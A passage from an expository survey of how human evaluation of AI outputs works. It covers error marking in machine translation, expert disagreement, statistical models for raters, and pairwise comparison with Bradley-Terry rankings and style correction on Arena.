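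Freitag and colleagues point out that the gap between human and machine translations looks much larger under MQM, but MQM also has a much longer scale. For Chinese–English, the lower-ranked human translation led the best machine translation by 1.41 points under MQM and 0.26 points in the professional ratings, while the eight machine translations were spread over 0.82 and 0.14 points. The human lead was therefore 1.7 times that spread under MQM and 1.9 times in the ratings, so by this measure error marking did not make the difference any clearer.

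The two methods did disagree about individual segments, where their correlation was only about 0.5 on Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. So a simple rating from professionals seems good enough to rank whole systems, as Freitag and colleagues also concluded, but the choice of method matters more when judging a single text.

Error marking also shows why one system is worse than another. In the English–German translations, annotators called 24% of accuracy errors major but only 2% of fluency errors. The machines had 3.3 times as many penalty points as the human translators for accuracy, and 2.1 times as many for fluency. A reader who judged mainly by fluency would therefore have underestimated how much worse the machine translations were.

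Almost all the automatic measures submitted to the competition agreed more closely with the MQM rankings than the official human ratings did. Researchers who tested an automatic measure against the official ratings might therefore have rejected a good one.

Expert error marking is expensive. The suggested cost in the MQM guidelines is about one US dollar per segment for three annotators. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking takes 951 segment ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English. At that price, ranking ten Chinese–English systems would cost roughly 12,000 dollars.

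### What the experts miss

Professionals who mark errors one by one still overlook many of them. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators to correct existing error marks on segments. Some translators received their own earlier marks without being told where the marks came from.

| Change to the translator's own marks | Chinese–English | English–German |
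|---|---|---|
| Kept | 81.3% | 83.4% |
| Changed | 7.8% | 6.4% |
| Deleted | 10.9% | 10.2% |
| New errors, as a share of the first marks | 30.1% | 41.0% |

For every 100 errors the translators had first marked in English–German translations, they deleted about 10 on a second pass and added 41, leaving about 131. Their first pass had found only about 69% of the errors on their final list. For Chinese–English, the figure was about 75%. The true share is probably lower, since a third pass might find more errors.

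Translators who corrected a colleague's marks added more marks, equal to 59% and 55% of the original number, and also deleted more. Some of these changes may reflect differences of opinion. But after a second pass, translators who had worked separately agreed more often about which of two translations was better, which suggests that many of the newly marked errors were real.

A second pass could do harm if people trust the marks already there. To test this, the researchers planted false errors by marking one or two random words as a major error where none of the three original annotators had marked anything. In Chinese–English, translators deleted 82% of these false errors and left 13% unchanged. In English–German, they deleted 71% and left 25% unchanged.

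A few translators accounted for many of the false errors that were kept. The median translator kept 9% of them in Chinese–English and 14% in English–German, but one English–German translator kept 79%. These translators were professionals who regularly do this work, so experience alone does not guarantee a careful check. Researchers can plant false errors to identify annotators who are not looking closely.

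### A cheaper way to mark errors

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a simpler version of MQM. Annotators highlight errors and call each one major or minor, but they don't assign categories. They then give the segment a score from 0 to 100, which organisers use to rank the systems. ESA thus returns to overall ratings, but annotators look for errors just before giving them. Its developers say it doesn't need experts.

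Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, cite median times of 34 seconds per segment for ESA and 49 for MQM. They doubt that this is long enough to find subtle errors. To test this, they had two new groups judge English–Russian translations from the 2024 WMT competition, seven by machines and one by a person.

One group consisted of native Russian speakers with advanced English who worked for the researchers. They used ESA, as the WMT annotators had, with guidelines that included examples of major and minor errors. The other group consisted of 13 professional translators with degrees in translation or linguistics. They used a new method with ten main error categories, five levels of severity, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

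| Annotators | Median time per segment | Errors per segment |
|---|---|---|
| WMT, using ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house, using ESA | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, new method | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The in-house professionals found five times as many errors as the WMT annotators with nearly the same procedure, so the results of error marking depend heavily on who does it and how long they take. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that the WMT annotators found, while the WMT annotators marked only 21% of the errors that the professionals found. Nobody had an independent list of the true errors, so some of the extra marks may be matters of taste. But the professionals would not have marked so many of the errors that the WMT annotators found if they had mostly been marking at random.

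Whether more careful reading favoured the human translation depended on the scoring method. When Popov and colleagues added up weighted errors, the human translation fell from first place with the WMT annotators to third with the professionals. By overall score, it rose from third with the WMT annotators to first with the professionals, though only 0.07 points out of 100 ahead of the best machine translation.

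The separate scores for accuracy and fluency help explain this. The professionals gave the human translation 80.8 for accuracy, below the best two machines at 83.7 and 82.4. They gave it the highest score for fluency, 87.1, compared with 84.1 for the best machine. Someone who judged by fluency alone would have preferred the human translation and missed that two machines scored higher for accuracy.

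Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose own system was among the seven. That system did not rank first on any measure under their method. A larger limitation is that the professionals differed from the other groups in training, time and method, so we can't tell how much the new method itself contributed.

### How current models compare with human translators

Freitag and colleagues' rankings show how badly crowd workers judged the systems of 2020, but not that people still translate better than machines. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examines how human translations ranked in later WMT evaluations that used MQM. A human translation came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. Annotators found at least one error in 19% to 87% of the human-translated segments, depending on the language pair.

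The 2025 competition was much larger. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 15 language pairs with a human translation. Annotators used MQM for two of them and ESA for the rest. In six of the 15, the human translation was in the top group, meaning no system did significantly better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best machine system, or tied for best, in 14 of the 16 pairs that people evaluated.

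The results look different when sorted by who did the judging.

| Annotators | Language pairs | Human translation in the top group |
|---|---|---|
| Professional translators or linguists | English to Chinese, Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Korean; Japanese to Chinese | 5 of 6 |
| Crowd workers with a good record | English to Egyptian Arabic, Bhojpuri, Maasai, Russian, Serbian and Ukrainian | 1 of 6 |
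| University linguists, researchers and students | Czech to German and Ukrainian; English to Czech | 0 of 3 |

This resembles the pattern from 2018 and 2020, when professionals rated human translations higher than other evaluators did. But each group judged different languages, and the quality of both the machine and human translations may have varied by language. English–Chinese is a clear exception, because professionals ranked ten systems above the human translation. The table is a reason to be careful with the overall result of six out of 15, but it doesn't show that the other groups were wrong.

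Some annotators worked very quickly. For English–Ukrainian, they took an average of 23 seconds per segment, and the English segments averaged between 95 and 179 words depending on the type of text. But Kocmi and colleagues found that slower annotators did not agree with one another more than faster ones did.

A translation researcher who checked the Serbian results found mistakes in the judging. Annotators had left some non-existent words unmarked, marked some correct passages as errors, and heavily penalised some translations for using the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. The researcher then marked nine translations of 40 documents again. The human translation did better than in the official results, but Gemini's was still clearly ahead, with higher scores and fewer errors, so careless judging doesn't explain why the human translation lost to Gemini here.

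The same researcher also marked unusually good passages, where the translator had moved away from the original wording to say the same thing in natural Serbian. These made up about 4% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. The highest share, 5.7%, came from a system that had finished in the middle of the ranking and made many grammatical errors. MQM gives no credit for such passages. Its best possible score is 0, which means no errors were found, so a dull translation and a brilliant one can both receive it.

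Beating these human translations also doesn't show that a system can beat the best human translators, because the professionals who produced them worked without the editing that a published translation would usually get. Tom Kocmi, one of the competition's organisers, described translators working under time pressure and fatigue and called claims of human parity unreliable, according to the trade publication Slator.

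People may now translate best when they correct a machine's work. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an LLM judge that ranked the translations in the 2026 competition. Translations that people made by correcting machine output had an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for those they wrote from scratch. The ranking alone can't rule out that the judge prefers wording close to the source, as crowd workers did in 2020.

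These results weaken one argument for expert evaluation. Freitag and colleagues treated the high rank of human translations as a sign that the professionals had judged correctly. That was reasonable for the systems of 2020, but an evaluation that ranks a machine first today may well be right. It is now more useful to check whether the errors evaluators found are real, which requires them to have marked each one.

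### Beyond translation

Outside translation, researchers have tested expertise and error marking separately. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, asked crowd workers and English teachers to rate stories by people and by GPT-2. The teachers' ratings distinguished the two kinds of story, but the crowd workers' ratings did not, despite strict screening of the workers. The crowd workers did better when they saw a human story beside GPT-2's.

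The teachers rated the stories without marking errors, so this experiment matches the first step in Freitag and colleagues' comparison, which went from crowd workers to professionals using the same scale. It is weaker evidence about the raters' accuracy, because a story has no source text to check it against. The teachers may have been right that the human stories were better, but the experiment shows only that they could tell a difference.

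Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2022), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, asked crowd workers rather than experts to mark errors in news-style paragraphs written by people and by several models. The workers used ten error categories, including redundancy, incoherence and violations of common sense, and marked more than 41,000 passages. Their marks showed measurable differences between human text and GPT-3's, which Clark and colleagues' crowd workers had been unable to tell apart.

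Marking errors didn't necessarily make each worker a good judge. Dou and colleagues combined many people's marks on many paragraphs, which can reveal an average difference even if most people miss most of the errors in any one text. Hosking and colleagues found that crowd workers can miss factual errors even when their task is to mark them.

Error marking is harder to apply to an essay or a research report than to a translation. A translator can notice an omission by comparing the translation with its source, but an evaluator has no equivalent text to check a research report against. Evaluators also can't mark a sentence as empty unless the marking scheme has a category for that. Without one, an accurate essay that says nothing useful may get a perfect score.

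## How far do experts agree with one another?

When there is no source text to check against, two experts can carefully read the same research report, or the same reply to a patient, and score it very differently. One may have missed something, but they may also have understood the question differently or want different things from a good answer. Closer reading won't resolve those last two kinds of disagreement.

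### Research reports by AI

Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, measured how far experts agreed about long reports by AI systems that search the scientific literature and cite what they find. They hired five annotators, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. Four specialised in computer science and one in mathematics. For each question, an annotator read reports by three systems and awarded gold, silver and bronze medals by personal preference, with ties allowed. Judging each set of three reports took 45 to 50 minutes.

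Two annotators ranked every set, and each ranking gave three pairwise comparisons, for a total of 600. They agreed on 55.0%. Each comparison could end in a win for either report or a tie, so guessing would produce about 33% agreement if all three outcomes were equally common.

In some of the disagreements, one annotator called a tie and the other chose a winner. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises from 55% to 82.9% if these cases get half credit. Half credit can't raise it that far, because even if all the other 45% of comparisons were of this kind, it would add only 22.5 points, for a total of 77.5%. If the researchers actually gave full credit, the annotators chose opposite winners in about 17% of comparisons.

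Agreement was also lower when the systems were more similar. It was 55.3% when comparing the two highest-ranked systems and 73.1% when comparing the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked. Low agreement may therefore be partly due to the reports being similar in quality.

### Near and deep expertise

The researchers then tested whether it matters how well an expert knows the exact question. In the "near-expert" condition, the four computer scientists each chose five existing questions in or near their own field. In the "deep-expert" condition, all five annotators each wrote five new questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research.

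The experts now also judged each report on separate criteria before awarding medals. They flagged irrelevant passages, scored from 1 to 5 how fully the report covered what they expected, and checked the citations for five to eight central claims. This raised the time for each set of three reports to 90 minutes. An LLM judge scored the same reports on the same criteria.

| Agreement with the LLM judge | Near experts | Deep experts |
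|---|---|---|
| Overall ranking | 65.0% | 57.3% |
| Relevance | 43.3% | 54.7% |
| Coverage | 58.3% | 60.0% |
| Whether claims have enough support | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Whether citations fit their claims | 50.0% | 50.7% |

Hwang and colleagues conclude that the LLM judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report, but not how a specialist would. They suggest that people who know the literature well have more specific expectations about how much evidence a claim needs. The pattern was reversed for relevance, perhaps because people who write a question know exactly what they meant to ask.

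The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The overall figures come from 60 comparisons by near experts and 75 by deep experts, so a gap of 7.7 points could easily be due to chance. The deep-expert condition also had different questions, an extra annotator and one different system. Because each person judged answers to their own set of questions, the table can't show whether deep experts agree with one another.

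In a follow-up, the annotators reviewed 151 cases in which they and the LLM judge had disagreed about a passage's relevance, along with the judge's reasoning where available. Near experts and deep experts both kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time. Near experts switched to the judge's answer significantly more often, while deep experts more often called the difference subjective. The near experts may have learned from the judge's reasoning, or found it persuasive because they didn't know enough to challenge it.

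The annotators also cared about different things. Hwang and colleagues compared each person's medals with the scores that person had given on the separate criteria. One annotator's medals mostly followed relevance and coverage, and another's followed relevance and support for claims. These profiles are rough because each is based on at most ten questions, but two experts with different priorities can disagree even when they give identical scores on the criteria.

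| | Coverage | Citations | Expert who gives coverage 70% of the weight | Expert who gives citations 70% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report A | 5 | 2 | **4.1** | 2.9 |
| Report B | 3 | 5 | 3.6 | **4.4** |

Both experts think that A covers more and B has better citations. They still choose different winners, and neither has made a mistake.

### The same faults but different verdicts

"Slop" is a popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people to define it, including specialists in language technology, writing, linguistics and philosophy. From their answers, and later discussions with copy-editors, the researchers built a taxonomy of seven codes:

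- **Density:** many words but little information
- **Relevance:** material that doesn't serve the request or the text's purpose
- **Factuality:** false or misleading claims
- **Bias:** a one-sided view, or no point of view where readers need one
- **Structure:** repetition and formulaic patterns
- **Coherence:** poor organisation, or ideas that don't connect
- **Tone:** unnatural, wordy, needlessly complicated or unsuitable language

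The density code covers sentences that are true but empty.

Three professional copy-editors, each with 15 to 30 years' experience, then applied the taxonomy to news articles and short answers to search queries. For each text, they said whether it was slop and then highlighted the faulty passages. All three judged the same 45 articles and 10 answers, so the researchers could compare their judgments.

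| Editors | Overlap of highlighted passages | Kappa for "slop" | AC1 for "slop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 | −0.12 | 0.07 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

The overlap is the share of one editor's highlighted text that the other also highlighted, while kappa and AC1 measure agreement on the verdict, corrected for chance. The editors largely highlighted the same passages but agreed little on which texts were slop. Editors 1 and 2 agreed least on the verdicts, even though their highlights were the most similar.

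The overlap scores may be too high. The formula gives a perfect score when neither editor highlights anything, and editors 1 and 2 highlighted the least. They averaged 4.8 and 3.1 passages per text, compared with 10.2 for editor 3.

If the overlap is roughly right, the editors saw many of the same faults but disagreed about how much they mattered. Texts with more highlighted passages were more likely to be judged "slop". But the instructions let editors mark minor faults in texts they did not consider slop, so each had to decide how many faults, and which kinds, made a text slop. Editor 1's verdicts were associated with problems of density, relevance, factuality and bias. Editor 2's were significantly associated only with density, and editor 3's with no single type of problem. The editors also gave their verdicts before highlighting anything, and might have agreed more if they had highlighted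 first.

The editors agreed most on the codes for factuality and bias, with AC1 values of 0.75 and 0.73, followed by density at 0.55 and coherence at 0.51. AC1 was 0.24 for both relevance and tone, and only 0.15 for structure. But kappa was no higher than 0.18 for any code, which suggests that much of the agreement was about texts where the editors didn't see the fault in question. On factuality, editors 1 and 2 agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.51, but each had a kappa of almost zero with editor 3.

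Annotators tend to agree more when a fault breaks a definite rule. In *Towards Diagnostic Feedback for Related Work Writing* (Al Sikaiti and Kochmar, 2026), four annotators with degrees in computer science or a related field marked faults in the parts of research papers that discuss earlier work. On ten shared documents, kappa was 0.83 for badly formatted citations, but only 0.43 for failing to connect earlier work to the author's own argument and 0.33 for unclear links between the cited works. The annotators often found unclear links in the same places but disagreed about where the faulty passage began and ended.

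### Why experts disagree

Suppose that two doctors score a model's reply to someone with a persistent cough. One gives it a 5 and the other a 2.

The first doctor to review a model's reply may overlook a wrong dose. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) attributes such random errors to causes such as tiredness, lapses of attention and insufficient knowledge. A second pass is a good way to correct errors from the first two causes, as it was when professional translators rechecked error marks.

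The doctors may instead have interpreted the scoring form differently. If it asks whether the reply is "complete", one may expect every possible cause of a cough and the other only the likely ones. A calibration meeting, in which evaluators compare their judgements on a few practice texts, can reveal such differences. After the slop study's pilot round, the editors found that some of them had marked every fault and others only the worst. They had also disagreed about whether "fluency" meant natural language or correct grammar. Most of their disagreements were about such matters, not about which passages were faulty.

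Experts can also disagree because the request itself is unclear. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether models' answers to health questions met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases overall. In a subset that other physicians had labelled by type of uncertainty, the rate was 28.0% when the request lacked context or was ambiguous, and 13.2% when there was no uncertainty.

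When the medicine itself was uncertain but the request was clear, the disagreement rate was only 13.4%. Perhaps doctors who would answer an open medical question differently can still agree that a model should say the question is open. Clearer requests should therefore reduce disagreement, though not by much, since the type of uncertainty explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Finally, both doctors may have noticed everything and understood the form in the same way, but disagree about what a good reply is. The reply tells the user to see a doctor at once, and one of them thinks this is prudent while the other thinks it is alarming. Rereading the reply or clarifying the form will not change that, but the researcher can report both scores and the reasons for them.

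A researcher can find out which of these explanations applies by showing each doctor what the other wrote. The first doctor might say "I missed that dose", "I didn't think the form asked about rare causes", or "I saw that advice and I think it's right".

### When calibration fails

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 replies by four models to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists used eight criteria, each with a detailed five-point scale, after spending 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together.

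The raters still agreed poorly. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the replies rather than from the raters. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight criteria, and values below 0.40 usually count as poor.

The experts agreed least on whether a reply made the limits of an AI system clear. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2, and explained in an interview afterwards that a reply earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that they were talking to an AI and not to a professional. Another thought that a reply did enough if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The first psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the second gave a 4.

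Jafari and colleagues conclude that such disagreements come from different clinical philosophies, and that more calibration would not resolve them. They also warn that long discussions might make experts conform without changing their minds. But the dispute about reminders also seems to come from an unclear criterion. A rubric could cap replies without an explicit reminder at 2, and the scores would then agree much better. Whoever wrote that rule would have decided the dispute, though, and the second psychiatrist would be applying a standard they reject.

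The researchers also argue that the strict psychiatrist was consistent, because they gave the highest scores for potential harm. However, the paper describes 5 as the best score on every scale in one place and as the most harmful in another. If 5 was the best, the strict psychiatrist considered the replies safer than the others did. The interviews are better evidence that the psychiatrists had different philosophies, but they come from only three people. Nobody scored the same reply twice, so we can't tell how often each psychiatrist would have disagreed with themselves.

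### Noise or information

Researchers have traditionally treated disagreement as noise and averaged it away. This works well if experts' scores differ from a shared view for unrelated reasons. If *r* is the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of the average of *k* raters is given by the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability of the average = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.82 for one rater's judgements on the main outcome and 0.948 for the average of four raters, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. The psychiatrists' overall reliability was 0.269, and averaging three scores raises it to about 0.53. By the same formula, reaching 0.90 would take 25 psychiatrists overall and 95 for the criterion about an AI system's limits.

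Some disagreement doesn't affect comparisons, even with few raters. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) had four raters score creative proposals by teams. The strictest gave an average of 3.05 and the most generous 5.36, and a standard measure of agreement was close to zero. But every rater scored every submission, so a strict rater lowered all the teams' scores alike. All four gave higher scores to teams that worked under one experimental condition than to those under another, so the researchers could still draw a conclusion.

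If raters judge different texts, a statistical model can estimate how strict each of them is. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses a Rasch model for summaries with scores from 1 to 5:

log(odds of giving *c* + 1 rather than *c*) = *θ* − *ρ* − *δ* − *τ*

Here *θ* is the quality of the summary, *ρ* the strictness of the rater, *δ* the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, and *τ* the difficulty of reaching the next score. An increase of 1 in *ρ* divides a rater's odds of giving the higher score by about 2.7. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same kind of model to judgements of hate speech.

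These methods work best when a strict rater is equally strict about everything. In the simple form above, the Rasch model gives each rater one number for strictness, so it can't represent someone who is harsh about weak citations but lenient about omissions. It also can't recover much information from a psychiatrist who gives nearly every reply a 2.

The HealthBench data suggest that how strict a physician is overall may matter little. Differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't separate the two because no physician judged the same case twice. Chance could be important. In research they cite, pathologists who looked again at borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. More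 raters would average out such inconsistency but would not remove stable differences of opinion.

Other researchers treat disagreement as information. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) objects that averaging assumes one true answer, although a question may be subjective or have several reasonable answers. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who asked people whether one sentence follows from another and found that disagreements persisted as they collected more ratings, which one would not expect from random mistakes alone. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) adds that majority votes can leave out the views of minority groups, especially when people judge whether language is toxic.

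Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) go further in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, arguing that preserving this variety of judgements is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They still separate legitimate differences from errors such as misread instructions, but acknowledge that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. In one study they cite, annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples in two datasets of preferences between model outputs, and pure error explained less than a quarter of those disagreements. They recommend publishing every annotator's judgement. When a single decision is needed, they suggest following courts, which issue one binding ruling but also record dissenting opinions.

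An average rating is useful for ranking systems, provided that the raters are a reasonable sample of the people whose opinions matter. It is much less useful for deciding whether a particular reply is acceptable. If one psychiatrist gives a reply a 4 for its warnings and another gives it a 2, the average is 3, a score that neither gave. In the mental health experiment, the psychiatrists disagreed most about replies that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts. Jafari and colleagues recommend sending contested cases like these for further review.

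Readers need the reasons behind individual scores as well as the scores themselves. If the doctor who gave a 2 in the cough example did so because of a wrong dose, that doctor is right, and presenting the 5 as an equally valid opinion would hide a dangerous error.

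## Does comparing outputs side by side give better judgements?

Suppose a lenient doctor scores two replies 5 and 4, and a strict doctor scores the same replies 3 and 2. They disagree about both scores but agree that the first reply is better. If the strict doctor had read only the first reply and the lenient doctor only the second, the worse reply would have scored higher, 4 to 3. Asking each doctor which reply is better avoids this problem, because a doctor's strictness affects both replies equally.

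### Why relative judgements are easier

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published a theory of such choices, the law of comparative judgement. It supposes that how good something seems to a person varies from one occasion to the next around a stable average, and that someone comparing two things picks whichever seems better at that moment. If the averages for outputs A and B are *a* and *b*, and the two impressions vary independently with the same standard deviation σ, then

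P(A seems better) = Φ((*a* − *b*) / (σ√2)),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. If A is better by one standard deviation, people should choose it 76% of the time. Researchers can also work backwards from the percentage to the difference in quality, so they can build a scale even though nobody has given a score.

Side-by-side evaluation is based on the assumption that people judge two things more reliably by comparing them than by judging each one alone. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, cite studies in which comparison made teachers' assessments of student writing more consistent and accurate. Hwang and colleagues add that evaluators who only state a preference don't have to learn and apply precise definitions of separate criteria, which helps when a request has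 no single correct answer.

Seeing two outputs together can also expose an error. If one summary of a clinic's records says that 31 patients had a cough and another says 13, at least one of them is wrong. The reader still has to check the records to find out which number, if either, is right. If both summaries give the same wrong number, comparing them won't reveal the error.

Comparing outputs doesn't settle disagreements about what matters, such as whether coverage or citations should count for more. Partly for this reason, Hwang and colleagues recommend using preferences to rank systems but not to judge single reports.

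### How to run a comparison

A fair comparison needs several precautions:

1. Give both systems the same request and the same source material.
2. Hide which system wrote which output.
3. Choose at random which output appears first or on the left.
4. Tell evaluators what to compare. "Which would you send to the patient?" and "Which has fewer factual errors?" can have different winners.
5. Decide in advance whether evaluators may declare a tie, and how to count ties.

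Arena, a website where anyone can compare two anonymous models, has had several problems with its votes. Some users ask the models who they are. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that the site discards votes from these conversations, which made up less than 4% of the total in July 2025. In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats with one model into comparisons between two. It found that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Placing the answers at random stops the preference for the left from helping any particular model, but it doesn't remove the same-company advantage. Arena now estimates both effects and adjusts its scores for them.

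The rule for counting ties can change the result. Suppose system A wins 45 of 100 comparisons, system B wins 35, and 20 are ties. A's win rate is 56% if ties are excluded and 55% if each tie counts as half a win. Some researchers instead report the share of "wins or ties", which is 65% for A and 55% for B. This puts B above 50% even though it lost more often than it won.

### From votes to a ranking

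The simplest ranking would list each system's share of wins, but a system that met only weak opponents would rank too high. The Bradley-Terry model, a method from 1952 that developers also use to train reward models, allows for the strength of the opponents. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of two systems, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

The formula resembles Thurstone's law but has a slightly different curve, which makes the arithmetic easier. The odds of A winning are its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. Under the formula, the natural logarithm of those odds, called the log-odds, equals *a* − *b*.

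Suppose A beats B in 60% of comparisons and B beats C in 70%. The odds are 1.5 and 2.33, so the log-odds are 0.405 and 0.847. If C's strength is set at 0, B's is 0.847 and A's is 1.252. The model predicts that A would beat C 78% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. Real votes are rarely this consistent, so a program uses logistic regression to find the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely.

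Arena ranks models this way. It rescales the strengths so that a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. On this scale, a 60% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind the Bradley-Terry model. The comparisons must be a fair sample, and a chain of comparisons must link every system to every other. Preferences must also be transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A beats C. People's combined preferences can violate this. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time, perhaps because each pair differs in a different respect. Bradley-Terry gives all three the same strength and predicts that each will win 50% of its comparisons against each of the others, which is wrong for all three pairs.

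### Correcting for style

A ranking of this kind measures what voters prefer, including any liking for long answers and bold text. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group that started the site as Chatbot Arena described a correction called style control. It treats a difference in style as though it were another competitor with a strength of its own. For length alone, the formula is

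log-odds that A wins = *a* − *b* + *γd*,

where *d* is the difference between the answers' lengths divided by their sum, and *γ* (gamma) is the effect of length, which the regression estimates along with the strengths. Dividing by the sum makes the gap between 20 and 40 tokens (*d* = 0.33) count for much more than the gap between 500 and 520 (*d* = 0.02). LMSYS then standardised *d* and added similar terms for headings, lists and bold text.

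If a model beats its rival in 60% of comparisons, its log-odds of winning are 0.405. If the greater length of its outputs accounts for 0.3 of that, then most of its lead comes from length, and the remaining 0.105 corresponds to a win rate of 52.6%.

When LMSYS applied the correction to Arena's votes, length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for the other three features. In an otherwise even match, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, on the scale for *d*, would win 56% of the time. In the corrected ranking, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

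The regression doesn't show why voters preferred a longer answer. Suppose the model in the example wrote more because it explained how to take a medicine safely, and this explanation was worth 0.2 of the 0.3. The right correction would then be 0.1, which leaves a win rate of 57.6%. Subtracting the full 0.3 would penalise the model for useful content. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and gave the example that including the reasoning in an answer may make it both longer and better.

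The correction also assumes that a feature has the same effect everywhere. Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and in August 2025 it stopped correcting its search ranking by default while it investigated. The effect of tone can vary too. For *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues had a language model classify the tone of answers on Arena. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time. The researchers suggest that the very negative answers won because users had asked for insults, with requests such as "Roast me". If so, a correction that treated harshness as a distraction would penalise a model for doing what the user wanted.

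The correction can also be too small, because it covers only the features someone thought to measure. When Chen and colleagues added tone and emojis to the original list, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. The expanded list still didn't include how confident the answers sounded.

### What experts do differently when they see two outputs

Song and colleagues tested side-by-side comparison with professional translators who regularly mark errors using MQM. The translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and chose the better of two translations without marking anything. The same three translators judged each translation in all three ways. The researchers chose ten pairs of systems, five for each language pair, and matched systems of similar quality because these are the hardest to compare.

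| | One at a time, marking errors | Side by side, marking errors | Side by side, choosing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

Working side by side raised agreement on which translation was better, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, but mostly by a small amount. Annotators also recorded more ties, apparently because they were less likely to mark a mistake in one translation and overlook the same mistake in the other.

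When both translations contained the same error, annotators who saw one translation at a time marked it consistently in 27% of Chinese–English cases and 45% of English–German cases. When they saw the two translations side by side, they did so in 68% and 79% of cases.

Only part of this improvement came from seeing the translations together. The translators marked errors one translation at a time in 2023, then reread the same texts side by side in 2024. Riley and colleagues found that translators mark many more errors on a second pass, and a second reading might also make them more consistent. Consistency also rose between translations that they never saw together, from 27% to 47% and from 46% to 64%. Song and colleagues think that making comparisons may have sharpened the translators' standards in general, but the second reading is another possible cause. Subtracting this general rise leaves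 about 21 and 16 percentage points, a better estimate of the effect of showing both translations at once.

Consistent marks can also be wrong. An annotator who mistakes a good phrase for an error in one output will probably mark it in the other as well. This is harmless in a comparison, because the two marks cancel out, but it makes the list of errors less accurate.

All three methods favoured the same system in nine of the ten pairs. In the tenth, annotators who only chose between translations slightly preferred the other system, but the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing without marking errors cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time, so it suits someone who only wants to know which system is better, but it doesn't record what was wrong with either.

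### Does comparison make style matter more?

Comparison could make evaluators more sensitive to style as well as to errors. Two equally good answers might get the same score when rated separately, even if the evaluator slightly prefers the longer one. If the evaluator has to choose between them, that preference decides the vote.

Comparing outputs side by side can make a preference for longer answers look like a large difference in quality. Suppose two models are equally good, but one always writes more. On 40 of 100 requests, evaluators see no difference in content and choose the longer answer. They split evenly on the other 60, so the wordier model wins 70 comparisons to 30. If evaluators could declare ties on those 40 requests, each model would have 30 wins. But allowing ties helps only if evaluators use them, and those who mistake length for thoroughness will still choose the longer answer.

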